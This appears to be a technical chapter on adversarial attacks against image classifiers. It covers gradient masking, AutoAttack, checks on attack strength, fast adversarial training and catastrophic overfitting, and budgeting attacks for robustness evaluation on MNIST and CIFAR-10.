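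Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, first broke the defence with a small repair to the JSMA attack. They divided the logits by T, used the gradient of the resulting probabilities, and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The original attack had succeeded on 0.45% of MNIST images at temperature 100. The modified one succeeded on 96.4%, changing an average of 36 pixels. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded on only 86% and changed an average of 45. This comparison favours the ordinary network, because the modifications were designed for distilled ones, but it gives no evidence that distillation helped.

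The three Carlini-Wagner attacks then succeeded on every image under every distance. The table gives their mean distortion for random targets.

| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| l2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| l-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner's conclusion that distillation added almost no value understates the CIFAR-10 results, where the l2 and l-infinity distortions rose by about 80%. Some of the rise may come from the attack, since the distilled network's much larger logits call for a different weight c. The distilled network was still easy to fool, because an l2 distortion of 0.60 is only about a third of the distortion from turning one colour pixel from black to white.

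Two further tests support the diagnosis. Papernot and colleagues found that the attack success rate on MNIST fell from 91% at distillation temperature 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100. With the Carlini-Wagner l2 attack, the mean distortion had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). Carlini and Wagner also tested a distilled network on adversarial examples computed on an undefended one. When they raised κ to 40, so that the undefended network misclassified the images by a wide margin, nearly all of the images fooled the distilled network too. An attacker could therefore defeat the defence without using the distilled network's gradients.

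### Other ways to lose the gradient

Defensive distillation is an example of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attack even though adversarial examples exist near the input. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can cause gradient masking, and how to adapt the attack to each.

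Some defences make the gradient uninformative by including an operation without a useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before the four-pixel classifier sees it. A tiny change to a pixel of 0.5 doesn't change its rounded value, so the gradient is zero. The attacker can get around this by running the model normally to compute its output, but replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. Here the attacker can treat the rounded pixel as equal to the original when computing the gradient. FGSM with a step of 0.16 then produces (0.34, 0.66, 0.34, 0.34), which the defence rounds to (0.3, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3). The margin is −0.9, so the attack succeeds.

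Other defences use randomness, for example by resizing the image by a random amount or switching off random parts of the network. The gradient then differs each time, so a step that helps against one random setting may do nothing against the next. The attacker can compute the gradient under many settings and follow the average, a method called Expectation over Transformation. One defence switches off random units, and its designers had tested it with only a single gradient step. Averaging ten gradients per step was enough to bring its CIFAR-10 accuracy to zero at a budget of 0.031.

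Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence runs a network many times in sequence, for example to clean up an image before classifying it. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives from all the repetitions, and the product may become tiny or enormous. An attacker can avoid this by searching only among images that the clean-up step leaves unchanged. The attack expresses these images as a function of other variables and adjusts those variables instead of the pixels.

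Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference whose developers claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven relied on masked gradients. The repaired attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly. The table gives accuracy under attack for four of the seven.

| Defence | Designers' test | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding pixels as strings of 0s and 1s, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
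| Removing and restoring parts of the image | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Moving the image towards more probable ones (PixelDefend) | 46% | 9% |

The pixel encoding made adversarial training less effective. A network with adversarial training alone kept about 50% accuracy under the same budget. The encoded network had trained against a weak attack, so it had not learned to withstand a stronger one. A masked gradient can therefore mislead the developer during training as well as testing.

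The attacks did not disprove the claims of the other two defences. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, and the other defence was a variant of it with a much weaker claim.

### Six checks on an attack

The following checks compare an attack's result with one it should match or beat. The third and sixth apply to a single attack, and the others need a second run.

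1. Compare PGD with FGSM at the same budget. PGD can take several smaller steps and correct its direction, so it should lower accuracy at least as far. If FGSM does better, PGD is probably stuck at a poor local maximum or using a bad step size.
2. Increase the number of steps. With a fixed step size and the same starting point, a longer run contains the shorter one, so accuracy can't rise if the program keeps its best image. If accuracy keeps falling, the original run was too short.
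3. Increase the budget until accuracy reaches zero. With an l-infinity budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and a deterministic model must give them all the same class. With ten equally common classes, a working attack therefore leaves at most 10% accuracy. With a budget of 1, the attacker can turn any image into any other.
4. Try attacks that don't use the model's gradients, such as random search or adversarial examples computed on another network. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the black-box result should not be better.
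5. Replace cross-entropy with the difference between logits. Both losses aim at the same error, so they should give similar accuracy. A large gap means that at least one of them provides poor directions.
6. Plot the loss at every step. It should rise and then level off. A line that is flat from the start suggests a zero gradient, and repeated swings suggest steps that are too large.

Athalye and colleagues explain the reasoning behind most of these checks and add a test with random points. If 100,000 random points within the budget include an adversarial example that the gradient-based attack missed, the attack needs improvement. They also expect the attack to succeed much more often when the budget is much larger.

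The pixel-encoding defence failed the fourth check in its designers' own results. Adversarial examples from another network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. A network by Atzmon and colleagues (2019) failed the fifth check. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 81.30% to 79.67%, but a loss based on logits reduced it to 41.16%. Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was exactly zero. Dividing the logits by a constant restored the gradient, as it had for distillation.

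A defence can fail a check without hiding its gradients. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network contains none of the devices described above, yet a black-box random search reduced its accuracy to 88.56%, while Auto-PGD reduced it only to 90.57%. The result still shows that Auto-PGD had not found the worst case.

The loss curve is the easiest check to misread. Durgule recorded PGD's path on 3,000 correctly classified images for each of several Fashion-MNIST networks. Adversarially trained networks with quite different robust accuracies had similar average loss curves, and their gradients changed direction by similar amounts. The number of steps before the first error distinguished the networks better. These networks were small, but Liu and colleagues' ten-class example also shows that a higher cross-entropy loss doesn't guarantee a wrong answer. A rising loss shows that the optimiser is making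 progress, but robustness still has to be measured by accuracy.

Some of this diagnosis can be automated. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021) define six measurements that detect problems in an attack's optimisation, and give a procedure for choosing a fix. They tested these on more than 15 models in three application areas and identified two kinds of failure that earlier work had missed.

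An evaluator should also check the attack's successes. Carlini and colleagues say an attack must stay within the limits a defence claims to withstand. Recomputing the distortion and the prediction from the saved images would catch errors like the one described in the 2025 note on multi-resolution ensembles, where the changes exceeded the stated budget.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a test that would avoid the common failures without any tuning by the user. Their AutoAttack combines four attacks that are unlikely to fail for the same reason:

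- Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, with cross-entropy loss;
- Auto-PGD with a loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR), aimed in turn at the nine most likely wrong classes;
- FAB, which uses gradients of the logits to look for the smallest successful change, aimed at the same nine classes;
- Square Attack, a black-box random search that changes square patches of the image and uses only the model's scores.

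Each gradient-based run has 100 steps, so an image that survives them all goes through 1,900 steps and 5,000 Square Attack queries. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Combining attacks this way can lower the measured accuracy even when their success rates are equal. If one attack breaks images 1 and 2 out of five and another breaks images 3 and 4, each leaves 60% accuracy, but together they leave 20%.

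The DLR loss avoids the scaling problem that defeated cross-entropy. For an image of class y it is

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the margin. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies the numerator and the denominator by 100, so the ratio stays the same and so does its gradient. With logits of 5, 3 and 1 and the first class correct, the DLR loss is −2/4 = −0.5, and with 500, 300 and 100 it is still −0.5. Cross-entropy falls from 0.14 to a number that 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero.

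The denominator uses the third-largest logit because the second-largest would make the loss useless. For a correctly classified image, the margin is the largest logit minus the second-largest, so the ratio would always be −1 and its gradient would be zero. The targeted version replaces the strongest rival with the target t and uses a different denominator:

−(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2).

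The ordinary logit difference also avoids vanishing gradients, but its size changes with the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient. In their tests, attacks using the logit difference were up to 21 points weaker than those using the DLR loss and never more than five points stronger.

AutoAttack left a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for 48 of 49 deterministic models from recently published defences. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack left robust accuracy 0.03 points higher than a test that had used 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

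The next table shows why one attack is not enough. It gives robust accuracy in per cent for four networks, including one by Xiao and colleagues (2020).

| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Atzmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
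| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |

The three gradient-based attacks gave results within half a point of each other on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. On Xiao and colleagues' network, FAB found no adversarial examples, and the random search beat every gradient-based attack by more than 11 points. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss was the most dependable of the four attacks across the 49 models. It was always less than 12 points behind the best single attack, while Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was once 89 points behind.

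### What AutoAttack leaves out

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack, which always runs the same attacks, as a minimum test for new defences. Carlini and colleagues also require an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defence, because they argue that existing attacks and their settings were developed against existing defences and may fail against a new one. Against the defence that rounds pixels, for example, all three gradient-based parts of AutoAttack would receive a gradient of zero, and only the random search could make progress. Someone who knew about the rounding could repair the gradient with one change to the code.

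Random defences need a modified version, in which Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each Auto-PGD step. They left out FAB because its results lie so close to the boundary that a slight random change in the model can undo them. The modified version lowered the reported accuracy in all nine tests of random defences, and by more than 10 points in seven. The targeted DLR loss needs at least four classes, so the standard version does not suit a two-class spam filter or a model that answers in free text.

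Evaluation practice in 2025 and 2026 is uneven. Liu and colleagues describe PGD and its variants, including Auto-PGD, as almost universal benchmarks. Durgule measured robust accuracy using 20-step PGD with three restarts, and the 2025 comparison by Zarras et al. used only gradient-based attacks. These choices are acceptable for an ordinary or adversarially trained network, but they give little protection against being misled by masked gradients.

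In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. The network picks a class, partly at random, and receives a reward if the class is right. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way kept 55.77% accuracy under 250 steps of PGD, compared with 5.00% for the same design trained normally.

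The l2 budget was 7.0, which is 14 times the 0.5 that Croce and Hein used for CIFAR-10 and is equivalent to changing every coordinate by about 32/255. High accuracy at such a large budget is a reason to suspect the attack. Adversarial examples computed on the normally trained network reduced the new network's accuracy to 8.29%, so it fails the fourth check.

Zou and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between successive PGD gradients. On the normally trained network it was about 0.8, so the attack kept a steady direction. On the new network it was about −0.2, so successive steps partly reversed each other. The researchers also attribute the new network's robustness to smaller gradients, but their l2 attack scales every gradient to length 1, so a small gradient doesn't shorten its steps.

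The new network's advantage almost disappeared under AutoAttack. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left it with 16.71% accuracy, compared with 15.42% for the ordinary network. The figures listed for Square Attack, 11.96% and 11.6%, may be cumulative across all four attacks, because accuracy never rises from one attack to the next and FAB's figure always equals the one before it. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that their training method disrupts the search for adversarial examples but doesn't remove them.

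The method did better when they combined it with adversarial training. Accuracy in the Square Attack column was 32.41%, compared with 19.55% for adversarial training alone. But the combination still fails the fourth check, because at the l2 budget of 7.0, applying PGD directly left 48.63% accuracy, while adversarial examples transferred from the ordinary adversarially trained network left only 22.56%. The combination may well make the network more robust, but an attack adapted to its unstable gradients could lower these figures further.

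## Choosing an attack for training, testing or measuring distortion

AutoAttack can take 1,900 gradient steps on one image because an evaluator runs it once, on a finished model. Adversarial training attacks every training image again in each epoch (one pass through the training set), so it needs an attack that takes much less computation. However, a network trained on such an attack can learn to resist that attack while remaining vulnerable to stronger ones.

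### Cheap attacks for adversarial training

Adversarial training with the min-max objective alternates between attacking the images and updating the weights. Mądry and colleagues use Danskin's theorem to justify treating the attacked images as fixed during the update. By this theorem, if the attack has found the true worst case for an image, a step down the ordinary weight gradient at that attacked image also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem requires a smooth loss and an exact maximum. Neither condition holds for a real network, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in their experiments.

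Ordinary training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images for 100 epochs takes five million gradient computations, one per image per epoch. An attack adds its own.

| Attack used in training | Gradients per image per epoch | Total for 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 million |
| FGSM | 2 | 10 million |
| PGD, 7 steps | 8 | 40 million |
| Carlini-Wagner l2, at 54,007 gradients | 54,008 | 270 billion |

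PGD needs no restarts here, because each image gets a new random start in the next epoch.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM examples, which they recomputed as the network changed. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, this cut a maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. They also trained one network with each pixel moved up or down by the full budget at random, and another with uniform noise, but these networks still had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% on FGSM examples. Random changes mostly cancel out, so they rarely give the network a difficult image to learn from.

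The 17.9% error rate covers only FGSM, the attack used in training, and there is a slight sign that it understates the network's vulnerability even to that attack. FGSM examples computed on the original network caused 19.6% errors on the adversarially trained one, slightly more than examples computed on the trained network itself, although a direct attack should be at least as effective as a transferred one.

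Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget had no robustness to PGD and did poorly on ordinary images. With a small budget, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar examples, and FGSM is then a reasonable attack to train against.

### Label leaking

FGSM training can go wrong through label leaking, in which the perturbation reveals the correct class. On the four-pixel classifier, FGSM with a budget of 0.15 adds (−0.15, 0.15, −0.15, −0.15) to every image of class A and the opposite pattern to every image of class B. A flexible network could learn to recognise the pattern and ignore the image.

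In their study of adversarial training at scale, Kurakin and colleagues found that networks sometimes classified FGSM images more accurately than unchanged ones, and named this effect "label leaking". They recommended one-step attacks that don't use the true label, such as a step towards the least likely class. Mądry and colleagues use the term more loosely, for a network that overfits to the narrow set of examples FGSM produces. PGD's perturbations are harder to memorise because they depend on the random start and on every later gradient.

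### Random starts and catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter revived single-step training in 2020 by giving FGSM a random start. Their attack moves each coordinate to a random point within the budget ε, takes one sign step of 1.25ε and clips the total change to ε. Measured in the direction that raises the loss, a coordinate starts between −ε and ε, so after the step it lies between 0.25ε and 2.25ε. Clipping leaves 62.5% of coordinates at the full ε and the rest spread evenly between 0.25ε and ε. Plain FGSM moves almost every coordinate by exactly ε, so the random start gives the network more varied examples while still using only one gradient.

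This makes catastrophic overfitting less likely but doesn't rule it out. In catastrophic overfitting, a network's robustness to PGD collapses partway through training while its accuracy against FGSM stays high. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, reproduced it by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255. Accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. In a second run with frequent checkpoints, the fall took 75 batches. Accuracy on unchanged images rose during the collapse, from 73% to 80% over 100 batches, so a developer who watched only the training loss and ordinary accuracy would have seen nothing wrong.

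The curved two-coordinate margin used earlier to compare FGSM with PGD shows how this can happen. FGSM's full step raised that margin, but a shorter step in the same direction crossed the boundary. A network trained only on full steps can learn this shape. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) reports it in a collapsed network that withstood FGSM steps of 6/255 but not of 2/255. Trying several step sizes along the FGSM direction can therefore test for the problem with only one gradient and a few forward passes.

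A short PGD run can miss the collapse too. In Pan's experiment, the network's accuracy rose to 86% under three PGD steps of 2/255, but ten steps defeated it.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, before the collapse, the attack starts to lower the loss on a few training images instead of raising it. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the collapsed network has almost completely forgotten features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) groups the collapse with backdoor attacks, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger.

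Pan instead compared the collapsed network's weights with a running average of its earlier weights. Moving from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness to PGD, so minimising the training loss did little to push the weights back. These accounts could all be true of the same collapse, but none yet establishes what starts it.

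### Single-step training in 2025 and 2026

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained the same network with more than twenty methods, using the same schedule and three random seeds for each. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the standard deviation over seeds for AutoAttack.

| Training method | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
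| FGSM | 42.5 | 37.3 ± 0.3 | 1,996 |
| FGSM with a random start | 48.3 | 43.1 ± 5.3 | 1,902 |
| SSAT | 51.5 | 38.3 ± 1.6 | 2,121 |
| ELLE | 47.2 | 32.5 ± 25.3 | 2,943 |
| LIET | 56.0 | 50.0 ± 0.2 | 2,605 |
| NuAT | 54.6 | 50.1 ± 0.2 | 2,937 |
| PGD | 46.3 | 44.3 ± 0.1 | 6,954 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 54.2 | 50.5 ± 0.2 | 7,027 |

SSAT shortens the FGSM step where a smaller one already fools the network, and ELLE encourages a locally linear loss. LIET removes label information from the training attack, and NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. Plain FGSM training looks better here than Pan's collapse would suggest, because the benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images and so excludes any later collapse.

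Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but this depends on which PGD result they are compared with. They say that every method in the benchmark uses weight averaging, yet they list PGD with and without it, and averaging adds six points. Against the averaged version, LIET and NuAT fall about half a point short on CIFAR-10 but take about 40% of the time. That is still a good trade-off, but NuAT doesn't keep it on the harder CIFAR-100, where it dropped to 14.4% under AutoAttack, while LIET reached 26.6% and PGD with averaged weights 26.9%.

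Two newer methods try to prevent the collapse. Pan's method resets the network to its averaged weights whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images drops more than eight points below its best. It reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 in about half the time of PGD training. Two of four runs collapsed without the reset and none of four collapsed with it, though Pan points out that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset also would not have been triggered in one of the collapsed runs, because PGD accuracy on the held-out images stayed high while robustness on the test set disappeared.

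Teymourian and colleagues' SORA method draws a random step size for each coordinate and lowers the maximum when the loss becomes more curved. It detects this by comparing two gradients that training already computes, one before the attack step and one after. In one FGSM run, the agreement between these gradients began to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA prevented the collapse on every dataset with the same settings, which would be an advantage over methods that need tuning for each dataset.

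FGSM can be enough when the developer isn't trying to withstand an attacker. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) used it to train world models, which predict what a robot's actions will do. They wanted smoother gradients that a planner could use to search for good actions. They found that training with FGSM improved planning about as much as training with PGD, with much less computation.

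For a classifier that has to withstand attacks, training with seven to ten PGD steps is the safer choice if the developer has enough compute. Otherwise, the developer can use single-step training with a random start, but it needs regular checks with PGD. Ten steps on 1,000 held-out images take 10,000 gradient computations per epoch, a tenth of what FGSM training uses. The final model still needs a stronger test, since SSAT's accuracy was 13 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD.

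### Testing accuracy at a stated budget

PGD with restarts is a good first check. If it reduces accuracy to 5% using 100 gradients per image, the evaluator can stop there. If accuracy stays high, the evaluator should confirm the result with AutoAttack, and then with an attack designed for the particular defence, before publishing it.

RobustBench ranks models by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has reduced them to. The figures below, from its CIFAR-10 leaderboard at 8/255 at the start of April 2026, show how much each stage matters.

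| Defence | Ordinary accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Best known attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top entry, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits* | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 |
| MeanSparse, added to the top entry's network | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| Stable neural ODE | 93.73 | 71.28 | 64.20 |
| Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.04 | 44.04 |
| Randomly started FGSM by Wong and colleagues | 83.34 | 43.21 | 43.21 |
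| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 18.50 | 7.40 |

MeanSparse would have ranked first if AutoAttack had been the only test. It removes small variations in the network's internal features, and Auto-PGD found more adversarial examples when it used a smooth approximation of that operation to compute the gradient. The neural ODE's accuracy fell another seven points on adversarial examples computed on the network it was built from. Longer random searches lowered the accuracy of the defence by Xiao and colleagues from 18.50% to 7.40%.

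Training with randomly started FGSM comes within a point of Mądry and colleagues' PGD training, using a smaller network. The top entry scores about 30 points higher than either because of a larger model and more data, including 300 million extra synthetic images, as well as better training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits* (2024) estimates from its scaling laws that current methods would level off near 90% on this test even with unlimited computation. On CIFAR-100, the best RobustBench entry in April 2026 had a robust accuracy of 42.66%.

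### Measuring the distance to the boundary

A minimum-norm attack suits an evaluator who wants to measure how far each image is from being misclassified. Under l2, DDN gives a good estimate in 100 gradients per image. Carlini-Wagner is a useful second check if the evaluator can compute thousands of gradients, because its penalty makes it follow a different path. Under l-infinity, Auto-PGD with a search over budgets did best in AttackBench. The smallest successful change to each image is the one to keep, whichever attacks the evaluator runs.

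The evaluator should report both the median distance, counting failed attacks as infinite, and the full curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget, because very different models can have the same median. Suppose the distances for five images are all 0.5 for one model, and 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 for another. Both medians are 0.5, but at a budget of 0.3 the first model keeps 100% accuracy and the second 60%.

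σ-zero is a reasonable default for finding how few pixels an attacker must change, using about 1,000 gradients per image. A random search such as Sparse-RS should follow it, because several gradient-based l0 attacks did badly on the robust MNIST network. Anyone reporting the result has to specify whether the count is of pixels or colour channels.

### Adversarial examples that carry over to another model

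An attacker without access to a model's gradients can compute adversarial examples on a substitute model and hope that they also fool the target. The smallest change that fools the substitute is a poor choice because it ends just past the substitute's decision boundary, and the target's boundary will be in a slightly different place.

Suppose the target is a second four-pixel classifier with weights (3, −2, 3, 1) and the same constant, −1.6. It also gives the mid-grey image a margin of 0.9. The smallest l2 change that reaches the original classifier's boundary has length 0.18 and lowers the second classifier's margin only to 0.072, so the second classifier still labels the image correctly. With κ set to 0.1, the Carlini-Wagner attack continues until the original classifier's margin is −0.1. The change then has length 0.20 and lowers the second classifier's margin to −0.02, so both classifiers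 mislabel the image. Increasing the distortion by 11% was enough because the two sets of weights are similar.

Carlini and Wagner ran this experiment on real networks by varying κ. Between two ordinarily trained networks, the share of examples that transferred rose roughly linearly as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. The distilled network described earlier needed a κ of about 40. These values don't apply to every network, because κ is a difference between logits and some networks have much larger logits than others, so an attacker has to choose κ by testing on a second substitute.

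A high κ helps less when the target is adversarially trained and the budget is fixed. Mądry and colleagues attacked their MNIST network with examples from an independently trained copy, using PGD with the logit-difference loss. Raising κ to 50 lowered the target's accuracy only from 97.0% to 96.4%.

The choice of substitute network can matter much more than κ. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network had 87.3% accuracy on unmodified images. Its accuracy fell only to 86.0% on PGD examples made with a normally trained copy of the network, but to 64.2% on examples made with an adversarially trained copy. An attacker who knows or suspects how the target was trained should therefore train the substitute the same way before tuning κ.

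### A worked choice with 200 gradients per image

A tester has a CIFAR-10 model, 1,000 test images and a limit of 200 gradient computations per image. The tester wants to measure the model's accuracy at an l-infinity budget of 8/255 and then its median l2 distortion. Neither measurement can replace the other, so the tester has to split the 200 computations between two kinds of attack.

| Run | Gradients per image | What it provides |
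|---|---|---|
| Classify the original images | 0 | ordinary accuracy |
| FGSM at 8/255 | 1 | a reference that the later runs should beat |
| Auto-PGD at 8/255, cross-entropy | 45 | accuracy at the budget |
| Auto-PGD at 8/255, DLR loss, new random start | 45 | the same, with a loss that fails for different reasons |
| DDN, 100 steps | 100 | an l2 distance for each image |
| Reserve | 9 | the extra gradient that some programs compute before their first step |

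Splitting 90 gradient evaluations between two losses is better than using them all in one long run, because a long run would yield no useful information if its gradient were masked. The full AutoAttack and a proper Carlini-Wagner search both need more than 90 evaluations.

Suppose the model classifies 870 of the original images correctly. The tester runs every attack on all 870, including those that an earlier attack has already broken, so that the results can be compared. That takes 870 × 191, or about 166,000, gradients.

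Suppose that, of 1,000 test images, FGSM leaves 540 correctly classified, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy leaves 465 and Auto-PGD with the DLR loss leaves 460. These results show no sign of masked gradients, because the iterative attacks beat the single-step attack and the two losses nearly agree. If 450 images are still classified correctly under all three attacks, the measured robust accuracy is 45.0%, with a sampling error of about three percentage points either way. If Auto-PGD instead left 700 images correct with cross-entropy and 460 with the DLR loss, the tester should suspect masked gradients and examine the defence before trusting either figure.

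A random search on the 450 surviving images needs only forward passes, so it adds a further check without counting toward the gradient limit. Publishing 45.0% as the model's robust accuracy would require running AutoAttack on the survivors, which would take up to 855,000 gradients and 2.25 million queries. Until then, 45.0% is only the share of images that withstood FGSM and two 45-step runs of Auto-PGD at 8/255.

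For the second question, the 130 images that the model misclassified without an attack have a distance of zero, and any image on which DDN fails has an infinite distance. The median over all 1,000 images is halfway between the 500th and 501st smallest distances, which is where the l2 curve of robust accuracy crosses 50%. A median over only the 870 correctly classified images would be larger, so the tester has to say which median is reported. The l-infinity runs can shorten some of these distances without any further attacks, because each successful perturbation also has an l2 length, at most 1.74, which replaces DDN's distance for that image if it is shorter.
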